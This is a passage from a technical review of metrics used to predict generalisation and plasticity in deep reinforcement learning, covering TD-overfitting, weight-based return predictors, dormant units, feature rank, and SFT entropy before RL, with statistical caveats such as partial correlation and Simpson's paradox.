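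Larger networks had lower errors here on both training and held-out steps, whereas in ordinary overfitting a larger network can more easily fit the noise in its training data. Fu and colleagues attribute this to a small network's inability to keep its values for different states apart, so that fitting one batch also shifts the values of other states, including those that supply the next targets. A large batch makes this worse because its gradient is less noisy and pushes more consistently towards the poor targets.

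They tested this by training a second, "passive" network on the main network's targets, without letting it influence those targets or the agent's actions. When the main network was small, the passive network had a high validation error whatever its own size. When the main network was 2,048 units wide, passive networks of 512 or 1,024 units fitted its targets well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the passive network.

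For the largest batch that avoids TD-overfitting, Fu and colleagues fitted a formula:

batch size ≈ (a / σ^α) × 1 / (1 + b × N^−β)

Here σ is the replay ratio, N is the size of the network, and a, b, α and β are positive numbers fitted separately for each task. For a humanoid learning to crawl, at a replay ratio of 1, the formula gives a batch size of about 270 when N is 2 million and about 1,200 when N is 20 million. At a replay ratio of 8, both batch sizes fall by nearly half. The formula has an average error of 49%, but precision matters little, since agents whose batches were two to eight times the recommended size needed only about 20% more data to reach the same return.

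*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) also finds that large batches hurt value learning, but the claim that larger networks can use larger batches may depend on the algorithm. In *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling*, Park (2026) trained PQN, a relative of DQN without a replay buffer, on ten Atari games. With the standard network, doubling the batch from 4,096 to 8,192 steps raised the average score in eight games. With two much deeper networks, quadrupling it to 16,384 lowered the score in seven games for one network and six for the other. This is close to the opposite of Fu and colleagues' pattern, although the batch sizes also differ and there were only three runs per setting. Park did not measure validation TD error, so the experiment can't show whether TD-overfitting was responsible. The deeper networks did better in most games when batches started small and grew as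 the agent's preferred actions stabilised.

The same setting can also affect validation TD error differently in networks of different sizes. Fu and colleagues varied how quickly the target network follows the main one on a task where a humanoid learns to stand. Faster updates correlated with higher validation error in networks 512 units wide (0.78) and with slightly lower error in networks 2,048 units wide (−0.69).

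### Predicting test return from an agent's weights

The second predictor does estimate performance on unseen levels. It adapts a method that Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) developed for image classifiers in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*. They trained about 120,000 small networks with different settings on four image datasets, and summarised each network's weights layer by layer with simple statistics such as the variance and the maximum. For each dataset, a model trained on half of the networks explained more than 98% of the variation in the test accuracy of the other half.

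Moulin and Elbers (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, applied the idea to PPO agents in two games. In Minigrid SimpleCrossing, the agent has to reach a goal through gaps in walls. They trained each agent on a single maze for 2 million steps and scored it by its average return on 1,000 test mazes. They used only one training maze per agent so that scores would vary widely and some agents would not generalise at all. In CoinRun, they trained 3,000 agents, each on 20 levels for 150,000 steps, and scored each one on 500 unseen levels.

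They then trained two kinds of predictor on pairs of weights and scores. One arranged all of an agent's weights in a grid, like the pixels of an image, and passed it to a convolutional network. The other computed seven statistics for each of the agent's three layers (the mean, variance, minimum, maximum and three percentiles), kept those that correlated best with the score, and passed them to an ordinary network. The table gives Pearson's correlation coefficient between predicted and actual scores.

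| Predictor | Minigrid | CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network on raw weights | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Network on weight statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

With a correlation of 0.568, the predictions account for about a third of the variation in scores. Raw weights did worse on CoinRun, possibly because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Reordering the units changes the input to the convolutional network but not the statistics or how the agent plays.

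The two games also needed different statistics:

| Layer | Kept for Minigrid | Kept for CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | minimum, 75th percentile, maximum | none |
| 2 | variance, minimum, 25th and 75th percentiles, maximum | variance, minimum, 25th and 75th percentiles |
| 3 | variance, minimum, maximum | variance, minimum, 25th and 75th percentiles, maximum |

Most of these measure how widely a layer's weights spread, and no mean or median was kept for either game. Weights usually spread out as a network trains, so the statistics may partly reflect how much an agent has learned.

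### Adding the prediction to PPO's loss

Moulin and Elbers then used the statistics-based predictor to train new agents. At each update, they compute the statistics of the agent's current weights, feed them to the predictor, and add its output to the objective:

new loss = usual PPO loss − 0.5 × predicted score

To lower the loss, the optimiser now also moves the weights towards values that the predictor scores highly. The predictor stays frozen, since otherwise the optimiser could lower the loss by changing the predictor to give higher scores.

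*Policy Evaluation Networks* (2020) had already proposed improving a policy with the gradient of a predictor, in this case a model that predicts a policy's return from a compact description of its network. *Parameter-Based Value Functions* (2020) pointed out that the predictions for image classifiers had not been used to guide training. Moulin and Elbers' version is new in that it makes predictions about unseen levels.

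They trained 30 agents with each version of PPO in each game for 1 million steps, and tested them every 50,000 steps on 1,000 levels not used to build the predictor. On average, the modified version had a higher test return throughout training in both games.

### How much the weight predictor adds

The predictor learns to predict test return, not the generalisation gap. That suits the aim of choosing an agent, but a high correlation is no evidence that overfitting can be detected from the weights, since a predictor can do well just by identifying agents that have barely learned the game.

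The most serious weakness is therefore the lack of a control for training return. Moulin and Elbers do not report how well training return, which is already in the logs, would have predicted the same scores. Results for image classifiers suggest that it could be hard to beat. Unterthiner and colleagues also tested their predictor on larger networks that overfit, because their small networks had almost no gap between training and test accuracy. Across three network widths, Kendall's τ with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32 for the predictions, and 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64 for training accuracy. The predictions also matched training accuracy slightly better than test accuracy. These results don't invalidate Moulin and Elbers' correlations, but they leave open whether the weights add anything to the training return.

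Minigrid might be an exception. If nearly every agent mastered its single maze in 2 million steps, training return would hardly vary, and a correlation of 0.941 would reflect real differences in generalisation. But SimpleCrossing has so few possible mazes that Moulin and Elbers added random noise to the agents' observations to make sure the test inputs were new. Some test mazes may therefore be noisy copies of a training maze. Several agents may also have trained on the same maze, so the predictor could have learned which weights go with which maze. Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per setting to avoid this kind of leak between near-identical networks.

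The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, while those of Cobbe and colleagues trained for 256 million. At that early stage, differences in test return probably come mostly from how quickly each agent has started to learn. The correlation of 0.568 could still be useful for dropping weak runs early, but it may not hold for fully trained agents, which are the ones people want to choose between. The modified PPO agents also trained for nearly seven times as long as the agents used to build the CoinRun predictor, so for most of each run it was scoring networks unlike those in its data. The modified agents still did better, which suggests either that the predictor works on a wider range of networks than expected or that the extra term helps for some other reason.

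One such reason could be that the term acts as an ordinary regulariser, since any pressure on the spread of the weights might help PPO a little. Training with a predictor fitted to shuffled scores would test this, but the study includes no such control. Moulin and Elbers also chose the factor of 0.5 by trying values between 0 and 2 and keeping the one that raised the generalisation score most. They did not tune standard PPO comparably, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of the new loss. The tuning does not affect the four correlations, which they measured before changing PPO.

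Finally, they tested each predictor only on the game it had learned from. Unterthiner and colleagues tested transfer between sets of images, and the rankings stayed fairly accurate, with τ between 0.60 and 0.80. There is no similar test for agents, but the two games needed different statistics, which is a reason to expect poor transfer. A predictor that works for one game can still be useful there, but building it takes a lot of compute. The 3,000 CoinRun agents used 450 million training steps in total, and Moulin and Elbers also had to run each agent on unseen levels to obtain its score.

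## Several metrics compared on the same runs

Most of the studies so far track one or two metrics, and each study uses its own agents, games and settings. When their results differ, any difference between their runs could be the cause. A few researchers have avoided this problem by logging several metrics on the same runs, but only some of them also measured performance on tasks the agents had not trained on.

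### Five metrics on changing mazes

*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) comes closest to a direct test. Juliani and Ash trained PPO agents on small mazes, each with a different layout of walls and jewels. The agent has 100 steps to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones. It gains 1 point for each blue jewel and loses 1 point for each red one. Training lasted ten rounds, starting with 100 mazes, and the task changed between rounds in one of three ways. "Permute" shuffled the squares of the input, "window" replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones, and "expand" added 100 new mazes to the existing ones.

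The correlations cover nine methods, including plain PPO, restarting from fresh weights every round, and remedies for plasticity loss such as ReDo. With three kinds of change, that makes 27 data points, each an average over five runs. The score for each point is

score = return after the last round − return after the first round

once for the training mazes and once for unseen mazes. Juliani and Ash subtract the first round because some remedies raise return from the start without slowing its decline. But an agent that goes from 8 to 7 gets a score of −1, and one that goes from 2 to 3 gets +1, although the first still plays far better. So even the score on unseen mazes is not quite test return, and like the generalisation gap it can favour the weaker agent.

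The five metrics were policy entropy, weight norm (the overall size of the weights), the size of the weight change between updates, gradient norm, and the number of dead units. Individually, weight norm and the number of dead units correlated significantly with the score, while gradient norm and weight change did not. Juliani and Ash point out that earlier studies of agents with replay buffers had found gradient norm and weight change informative.

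They then fitted a regression with all five metrics at once, so each coefficient estimates the effect of one metric with the other four held constant. The metrics have different units, so only the signs and p-values in the table are comparable. A p-value is the chance of getting a coefficient at least this far from zero if the metric had no link to the score.

| Metric | Coefficient, training mazes | p | Coefficient, unseen mazes | p |
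|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy entropy | +1.63 | 0.083 | −1.41 | 0.221 |
| Weight norm | −1.83 | 0.004 | +1.13 | 0.148 |
| Weight change | −35.5 | 0.790 | +327.9 | 0.044 |
| Gradient norm | +0.57 | 0.002 | −0.06 | 0.801 |
| Dead units | +0.51 | 0.932 | −21.6 | 0.003 |

Weight norm and gradient norm predict the score on training mazes, and dead units predict it on unseen mazes. All five coefficients change sign between the two columns, although no metric has a coefficient clearly different from zero in both. A researcher who had chosen metrics by their link to training return would have kept weight norm and gradient norm, which are weak predictors of the score on unseen mazes, and dropped dead units, the strongest predictor of it.

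Juliani and Ash write that only dead units remain predictive on unseen mazes, but the p-value for weight change, 0.044, is also below the usual cut-off of 0.05. That is weak evidence among ten coefficients, and the evidence for dead units is much stronger. Still, 27 points are few for five correlated metrics. The analysis also pools the three kinds of change. Under "expand", even an ideal agent's training return should fall as the set of mazes grows, while its return on unseen mazes should rise. If the kind of change also affects the weights or the dead units, it accounts for some of the correlation, and the regression has no term for it.

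Juliani and Ash left layer normalisation and CReLU out of the 27 points because both directly affect weight norm and dead units. CReLU is an activation function that passes on both the positive and the negative part of each signal. Excluding the two methods makes the correlations cleaner but also easier to obtain, and many current agents use layer normalisation.

Layer normalisation is also the clearest case in which scores on the training mazes and unseen mazes diverge. Under "permute", agents with layer normalisation did about as well on the training mazes as agents that restarted every round (p = 0.45), but on unseen mazes they did far worse than the restarted agents and worse even than plain PPO. Under "window" and "expand", they did not differ significantly from restarted agents on unseen mazes. A penalty on large weights had a similar effect under "permute", with no detectable drop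 in score on the training mazes (p = 0.94) but a significant drop on unseen mazes (p = 0.02). Combining layer normalisation with a constant pull towards the initial weights restored both scores.

The same remedies ranked similarly on CoinRun and two other ProcGen games, Jumper and FruitBot. But the study measured correlations with the five metrics only in the mazes, so it doesn't show whether dead units would also predict the score in ProcGen.

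### Weight norm in other experiments

Weight norm is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, though some researchers log the average squared weight instead. It takes the least computation of any metric because it needs no data. Researchers usually worry that large weights are harder to change, since an update of a given size alters them by a smaller fraction.

Like sharpness, the metric can change even when the function the network computes does not. The two-weight network from the earlier example has a norm of about 1.4 with weights of 1 and 1, and about 10 with weights of 10 and 0.1.

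In experiments, the link between weight norm and plasticity loss depends on the task. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) trained 128 DQN agents with different tasks, inputs, optimisers and seeds. Agents with larger weights tended to lose more plasticity when the inputs were CIFAR-10 photographs, but slightly less when they were handwritten digits, and both correlations were weak. The paper argues that a real cause should correlate with its effect in the same direction whatever else the researchers vary, so the change of sign counts against weight norm as an explanation.

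Weights also grow in networks that can still learn. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) tested a standard network on five sequences of image-classification tasks. The network lost plasticity on only three of them, but its weight norm rose on all five. According to *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024), the growth is often largest in networks with layer normalisation, which many people add to preserve plasticity.

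A small weight norm can be a bad sign too. *Load Balancing Neurons* explains that weight decay steadily shrinks all weights, and dormant units receive no gradient to counteract this. For a fixed network design and amount of decay, the weight norm therefore partly reflects how much of the network is still active. On the same runs, effective rank put the training methods in order on the first of the paper's two benchmarks, while the spectral norm, the largest factor by which any layer can stretch its input, was less consistent.

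*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) measured accuracy on unseen images rather than the ability to learn. Its networks trained for a while before continuing with the full training. At the end of the first stage, the paper recorded weight norm, the distance of the weights from their initial values, feature rank and the share of inactive units, then correlated each with final test accuracy. None showed a strong correlation that held across datasets and network designs, though distance from the initial values showed a faint trend.

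*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (2025) varied how many copies of a game an agent plays at once, across four games. Agents that played more copies had smaller weights, fewer dormant units and gradients with fewer extreme values. Because a single setting drove all three metrics, runs like these cannot show which of them matters for return, or whether any does.

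### Sixty-four versions of one agent

Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) ran the largest comparison, in *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*. They started from SAC and combined three families of additions, which limit overestimated values, regularise the value network (for example with layer normalisation), or preserve plasticity (for example by periodically resetting the whole network). Each family has three methods plus the option of using none, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 designs. They trained each design on 14 simulated control tasks, at replay ratios of 2 and 16, with 10 seeds, for a total of nearly 18,000 runs.

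Seven tasks come from the DeepMind Control suite, including two in which a simulated dog has to trot or run, and seven from MetaWorld, where a robot arm pushes, pulls or hammers objects. Nauman and colleagues recorded the share of dormant units, feature rank, gradient norm, weight norm and two more:

overestimation = the network's value estimate − the return the agent actually collects from there

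overfitting = validation TD error / training TD error

They then computed Spearman's coefficient between each metric and return, separately for the dog tasks, the other DeepMind tasks and MetaWorld.

Overestimation had the strongest correlation with return on both benchmarks, and the correlation was negative in 13 of the 14 tasks. Part of this follows from the formula, because overestimation is the estimated value minus the agent's actual return. If two agents both estimate a value of 50, but one collects 40 and the other 10, their overestimation is 10 and 40, and the difference comes entirely from their returns. Measuring overestimation also takes extra episodes, which already show the return.

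The metric that best tracked return also varied by task. On the dog tasks, where values were most inflated, gradient norm tracked return better than overestimation did, and larger gradients went with lower return. Larger gradients also went with lower return in MetaWorld, where gradient norm and weight norm ranked just behind overestimation. On the other DeepMind tasks, larger gradients went with higher return. When the DeepMind tasks were analysed individually, larger gradients went with lower return in only four of seven, although runs with extremely large gradients did badly everywhere.

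Dormant units had a strong negative correlation with return on the DeepMind tasks. In MetaWorld's Reach, where the arm only has to move to a point, agents with many dormant units did better. Nauman and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is so easy. The overfitting ratio was the least stable metric, and its correlation with return was positive on some tasks and negative on others. The best runs had a ratio close to 1, which means their errors on held-out and training steps were similar.

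The correlations combine runs at both replay ratios. At a ratio of 16, the overfitting ratio was higher and MetaWorld gradients were orders of magnitude larger. If return also differs between the two replay ratios, a pooled correlation partly reflects that difference rather than differences between agents. Nauman and colleagues note that the negative link between gradient norm and return appears mainly at the high replay ratio and on harder tasks. They hide correlations with a p-value above 5%, but this removes very little with so many runs. With the 2,560 runs from the two dog tasks alone, a coefficient of 0.04 would pass.

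The designs use different methods, so the study also shows how a fix for one problem affects the metrics. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed to reduce it. ReDo and full resets both lowered gradient norm, overestimation and the share of dormant units in MetaWorld and on the DeepMind tasks other than the dogs, but full resets led to higher returns. These three metrics therefore give little help in choosing between the two methods.

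The study provides a lot of evidence about which metrics accompany failed training in SAC. It provides none about performance on new levels, because all these returns come from the tasks the agents trained on.

### When no metric separates the agents

The metrics in that study had large failures to detect, but there may be nothing to detect among agents that all train reasonably well. *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2024) compared agents that learn 26 Atari games from only 100,000 steps each, about two hours of play. The agents used different auxiliary losses, which train the network to predict its own future features. Two of these losses also push the features to be independent of one another, which should raise their rank, and Çağatan and Akgün expected this to explain the scores.

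One study measured the rank of three layers and the share of dormant units in three agents, with ten runs per game. The agents' scores, averaged over the middle half of the results on a scale where a human gets 1, were 0.32, 0.29 and 0.26. The ranks often converged to the same value, and where they differed, the differences did not match the scores. Dormant units showed no clear pattern either. With only three agents and such similar scores, this is weak evidence against the two metrics in general, but it suggests they are of little use for choosing between competent agents. Similarly, in *PRIME*, policy entropy fell steadily under all three training methods, including the one whose return dropped abruptly while its share of dormant units stayed low.

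Sometimes an intermediate value of a metric is best. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, trained DQN agents to reach one goal in a maze, then froze the layers that produce the features. They trained a new value network on those features to reach each of 173 goals. This measures how well the agent learns new tasks with old features, which differs from both test return and plasticity. The study covers 150 sets of features, from 30 designs with five runs each.

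Wang and colleagues measured six properties, including complexity reduction and diversity. *Complexity reduction* is high when values change gently from one set of features to another, so that little work remains for the value network. *Diversity* is high when states with similar values still have distinct features. ReLU networks performed better when they scored higher on either property, and performance clearly dropped at low scores. The other networks used FTA, an activation function that sorts each signal into one of 20 bins, so that few outputs are active at a time. Every FTA network scored higher than every ReLU network on both properties, but the three FTA networks that performed best had some of the lowest scores among the FTA networks. A rank correlation could therefore be positive for one activation function and negative for the other, although both patterns fit a single curve that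 peaks in the middle.

Training the agents on an auxiliary task with five extra, imaginary goals made the features of different states overlap less in both ReLU and FTA networks. In the ReLU networks, overlap fell from very high to medium, and transfer improved. In the FTA networks, it probably fell to very low, and transfer got worse. Wang and colleagues also report that their early results had little consistency until they had tuned the agents properly, so sweeps that include many failed runs may be unreliable.

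### Language models before reinforcement learning

Developers usually fine-tune a language model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and they would like to know in advance which fine-tuned version will end up best. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model that writes code. They fine-tuned it for between 1.0 and 5.8 passes through the same data, with three seeds, and then trained every version with the same 400 steps of reinforcement learning. During those steps they checked what share of 40 held-out programming problems each version could solve within ten attempts, and they recorded its highest score. The table shows averages over the seeds.

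| Passes of fine-tuning | Entropy before | Solved per attempt before | Best share solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The version with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning was the worst one afterwards. Across the 15 combinations of depth and seed, the Spearman correlation with the outcome was −0.74 for accuracy per attempt and +0.63 for entropy. When Aphale and Liu subtracted each seed's average to leave only differences within a seed, the correlations were −0.75 and +0.69.

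Their explanation starts from how the algorithm, GRPO, learns. The model makes a group of eight attempts at a problem, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the group teaches nothing. With a probability p of success per attempt,

chance of an uninformative group = (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸

The most heavily fine-tuned version started with a success rate of 0.187, which gives a 19% chance that eight independent attempts all fail. By step 200 its success rate had fallen to 0.02, and the chance was 85%. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to low entropy, which makes the eight attempts nearly identical.

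The formula explains why a collapsed model stays collapsed, but it predicts the wrong direction when applied before reinforcement learning. At these low success rates, a higher p means more informative groups, yet the versions with higher p ended up worse. The evidence for entropy is also weaker than the coefficient of 0.69 suggests, because subtracting the seed averages removes differences between seeds but not differences in the number of passes, the only thing the researchers varied. The number of passes, which needs no measurement, ranks the five average outcomes perfectly, whereas entropy is higher at 3.8 passes than at 1.9 and 2.9 even though the outcome is worse.

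The link did not hold in one further experiment. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability on every possible word, gave the most heavily fine-tuned version the highest entropy in the study and raised its success per attempt to 60%. After reinforcement learning, that version had the worst outcome, 21.4%, though this result comes from a single seed.

The correlations exclude a second model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, because its versions hardly differed. Four depths of this model ranked in the same order by accuracy within ten attempts before reinforcement learning as by accuracy afterwards, the reverse of the pattern in Qwen. However, the final scores were all between 84% and 88%.

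*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found the opposite sign for accuracy per attempt. It covered hundreds of trained models with up to 12 billion parameters, scored on seven collections of maths problems. The accuracy predicted from the fine-tuned model's success per attempt had a Spearman correlation of 0.69 to 0.78 with the final accuracy. More fine-tuning examples often raised accuracy both before and after reinforcement learning, which probably explains the positive sign. The exceptions resemble the Qwen result. Training on the shortest solutions, for example, raised accuracy quickly at first but led to a clearly lower final score than training on random ones.

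Two other predictors did better. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts reached 0.92 to 0.98, and the loss on held-out worked solutions reached 0.90 to 0.94 when the models differed only in how much they had trained. The loss doesn't help choose between training datasets, because each dataset has its own held-out examples. Aphale and Liu also found a positive sign for success within 64 attempts, at +0.57, although it varied little between their versions. Of the predictors that both studies tested, only this one kept its sign. But it requires running the model many times on test problems, so by a strict definition it is an early test score and not a training-dynamics metric. Kang and colleagues left out Qwen3-4B, whose final accuracy stayed nearly the same whatever its fine-tuning.

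### The signs side by side

In the table, a plus means that higher values of the metric went with higher values of the outcome, so a plus is bad when the outcome is plasticity loss or the generalisation gap. The entries for Juliani and Ash are from their joint regression.

| Metric | Study | Outcome measured | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight norm | Juliani and Ash | change in return, training mazes | − |
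| Weight norm | Juliani and Ash | change in return, unseen mazes | unclear |
| Weight norm | *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* | plasticity loss | + with photographs, slightly − with digits |
| Weight norm | *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* | accuracy on unseen images | inconsistent |
| Dead units | Juliani and Ash | change in return, training mazes | unclear |
| Dead units | Juliani and Ash | change in return, unseen mazes | − |
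| Dormant units | Nauman and colleagues | return on the training task | mostly −, but + on Reach |
| Dormant units | Çağatan and Akgün | score on the training game | none |
| Feature rank | Gulcehre and colleagues | return on the training game | + for ReLU, none for tanh |
| Feature rank | Çağatan and Akgün | score on the training game | none |
| Gradient norm | Juliani and Ash | change in return, training mazes | + |
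| Gradient norm | Juliani and Ash | change in return, unseen mazes | unclear |
| Gradient norm | Nauman and colleagues | return on the training task | − on dog and MetaWorld tasks, + on the rest |
| Overestimation | Nauman and colleagues | return on the training task | − in 13 of 14 tasks |
| Validation / training TD error | Nauman and colleagues | return on the training task | varies by task |
| Function interference | Bengio and colleagues | generalisation gap | + for classifiers, − for Double DQN |
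| Complexity reduction | Wang and colleagues | learning new goals with frozen features | + for ReLU, best at the low end for FTA |
| Entropy before reinforcement learning | Aphale and Liu | success on held-out problems | +, except with label smoothing |
| Success per attempt before reinforcement learning | Aphale and Liu | success on held-out problems | − |
| Success per attempt before reinforcement learning | Kang and colleagues | accuracy on seven maths benchmarks | + |
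| Loss on held-out solutions | Kang and colleagues | accuracy on seven maths benchmarks | − |

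## Why a correlation found in one set of runs fails in another

Several metrics in the table have a plus in one study and a minus, or no clear sign, in another. People still read them as signs of generalisation, partly because a simple argument seems to guarantee the link:

1. The metric measures how well the network can still learn.
2. A network that cannot learn cannot generalise.
3. So the agent with the better value of the metric will generalise better.

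*V-Simba* (2026), which proposes a network design for controlling simulated robots from images, comes close to making this argument. It says consistent generalisation is crucial because an agent's data keep shifting, and it treats a high share of dormant units as a sign of lost capacity. But the metrics often fail to measure capacity, and even if they measured it reliably, the conclusion would not follow.

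### Testing the capacity argument

Researchers can check a metric by measuring capacity directly, with extra training. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* did this for its 128 DQN agents, which were trained to classify images. Every 5,000 steps, the researchers trained a copy of the network for 2,000 steps to fit random functions. The classification task had three versions. In the first, every correct answer earned a reward. In the second, the labels were random. In the third, only one class earned a reward, and each correct answer moved the agent one class closer to it.

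Like weight norm, other metrics had correlations with capacity that changed sign. The sign depended on the type of image for the rank of the weight matrices, and on the reward scheme for feature rank and feature sparsity. On many tasks there was no correlation.

*Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* gives a clearer counterexample. When a network with CReLU activations was trained on CIFAR-100 five classes at a time, its accuracy dropped almost to chance after about ten tasks. Yet CReLU had the highest effective rank on every benchmark, including this one. One likely reason for the high rank is that CReLU produces two outputs per unit, which allows a higher rank.

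Even a perfect measure of the ability to learn would not predict generalisation, because memorising takes the same ability. The CoinRun agents that memorised their 100 training levels had no trouble fitting data. In fact, the random functions in the 128-agent study can only be memorised:

target = a + sin(100,000 × f(x))

Here f is a randomly initialised network and a is the current network's average prediction. The factor of 100,000 makes the sine oscillate so fast that two nearly identical images get unrelated targets. Fitting these targets shows that a network can store arbitrary answers, but it is little evidence that the network treats similar situations alike.

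A network can also lose its ability to generalise over time while still fitting its training data. In another experiment, *Preserving Plasticity* tested a deep network without activation functions, which can compute only linear functions. Over a series of tasks that reassigned the labels of CIFAR-10 classes, the network kept its training accuracy, but its accuracy on unseen images declined.

The weaker claim that an agent needs some capacity in order to generalise is surely true, but this requirement helps tell agents apart only when some of them fail to meet it. In a hypothetical sweep of 100 runs, some are healthy and some have collapsed. In the healthy runs, rank averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, test return averages 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and the two are unrelated. In the collapsed runs, both are close to 0.

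| Collapsed runs in the sweep | Pearson correlation between rank and test return |
|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 0.68 |
| 2 of 100 | 0.19 |
| none | 0 |

Rank does not help choose between healthy agents in any of the three cases. The correlation depends only on how many failures the sweep contains, so a researcher who tunes carefully will find a weaker correlation than one who tries extreme settings.

### Settings that move the metric

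A setting can change a metric directly, whatever it does to the agent's play. Gulcehre and colleagues found that switching from ReLU to tanh raised the final rank by about 67. Here are six invented runs in which the switch does this and nothing else:

| Activation | Rank | Return |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 40 | 4 |
| ReLU | 60 | 6 |
| ReLU | 80 | 8 |
| tanh | 107 | 4 |
| tanh | 127 | 6 |
| tanh | 147 | 8 |

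Rank and return correlate perfectly within each activation function, but over all six runs the coefficient is 0.44. If tanh also lowered every agent's return by 3 points, the coefficient would be −0.29. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. Gulcehre and colleagues looked for it by splitting their runs into groups with similar settings, and found no consistent trend within the groups that vanished when they combined them. In their data, the link between rank and return was mostly missing within the tanh runs.

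They also drew a causal graph of the problem, in which both rank and return depend on the task, the learning rate, the network design and factors that researchers don't set directly, such as the number of dead units. Researchers can't set rank directly either, so they can raise it only by changing something else.

Network depth is another such setting. In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), deeper networks had a larger share of dormant units, lower effective rank, smaller gradients and lower returns. Across these runs, each of the three metrics would look like a good predictor of returns, even though the runs differ only in depth.

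In the same experiment, only the shallow networks, which played better, had a loss surface with high total curvature. This is surprising because Klein and colleagues list high curvature among the common signs of lost plasticity. Dead units may explain part of this. When Gulcehre and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a small game called Catch, 92% of its curvature values were close to zero after 900,000 updates, which they attribute to its dead units. Changing the weights of a dead unit has no effect on the loss, so the surface is flat in those directions. A flat loss surface can therefore mean either a robust solution or a partly dead network.

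### One name for several quantities

A correlation can also fail to carry over because the second study measures something else under the same name. *Plasticine* (2025), a toolkit for research on plasticity loss, defines effective rank as the exponential of an entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ ln pₖ)

where pₖ is the share of the k-th singular value in the total. Take two invented layers, P with singular values 80, 15, 4.5 and 0.5, and Q with 50, 49.5, 0.5 and 0.

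| Definition | Layer P | Layer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Singular values needed for 99% of the sum (Kumar and colleagues) | 3 | 2 |
| Singular values needed for 99% of the sum of squares (Moalla and colleagues) | 2 | 2 |
| Exponential of the entropy (*Plasticine*) | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Network P has a higher rank than network Q by one definition, a lower rank by another, and the same rank by the third. If P's agent plays better, one paper could find that higher rank goes with higher return and another could find the opposite, even if both studied the same networks.

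Papers also measure dormant units differently. *The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* cites Sokar and colleagues for its measure, but its formula uses an absolute cut-off instead of their relative score.

### Training progress as a common cause

Test return and many metrics change as an agent learns, so the two can correlate just because both follow progress in training.

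Partial correlation estimates how much of the link remains once training return is held fixed. With M for the metric, A for training return and T for test return, the formula is

r(M, T given A) = (r_MT − r_MA × r_AT) / √((1 − r_MA²) × (1 − r_AT²))

Suppose a metric correlates at 0.7 with training return and at 0.56 with test return, and training return correlates at 0.8 with test return. If training return were the only connection between the metric and test return, we would expect them to correlate at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which they do. Their partial correlation, controlling for training return, is therefore zero, so the metric adds nothing to the training return already in the logs.

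The denominator here is about 0.43. If the metric's correlation with test return were 0.66, the partial correlation would be 0.23. If it were 0.40, the partial correlation would be −0.37, so among agents with equal training returns, those with a higher value of the metric would tend to do worse on new levels.

Holding training return fixed also makes the choice between test return and the generalisation gap unimportant, because a metric's partial correlations with the two have the same size and opposite signs.

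Partial correlation accounts only for straight-line relationships, and it corrects too little when training return is noisy. In the example, suppose that 0.7 and 0.8 are correlations with an agent's true average return on the training levels, and that the measured training return correlates at only 0.9 with this average. The measured correlations would then be 0.63 and 0.72, and the partial correlation would be 0.20 even though there is no direct link.

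A partial correlation of zero also doesn't show that the metric has no causal effect. If dormant units slow learning, and this lowers return on all levels, then they harm test return entirely through training return, and the partial correlation is still zero. The calculation can show that a metric adds nothing to a forecast based on training return, but not whether changing the metric would improve test return.

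Most studies report only how a metric relates to return on the training task. The three correlations constrain one another, so we can work out how much this reveals:

r_MT lies between r_MA × r_AT − d and r_MA × r_AT + d

where d is the denominator of the partial correlation. With 0.7 and 0.8, the correlation between metric and test return could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.99. If both were 0.5, it could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Even the sign is certain only if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1. It is therefore no mathematical surprise that all five of the coefficients that Juliani and Ash estimated changed sign between training mazes and unseen ones, although several of those changes may be noise.

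### When the best value is in the middle

For some metrics, neither high nor low values are always good. In Gulcehre and colleagues' sweep, rank was low at both the lowest and the highest learning rates. It peaked at lower learning rates after 20 million updates than after 1 million, because agents with high learning rates had started to collapse and those with low ones were only beginning to learn useful behaviour. Whether a higher learning rate goes with a higher or lower rank therefore depends on the range of learning rates tested and on when training stops.

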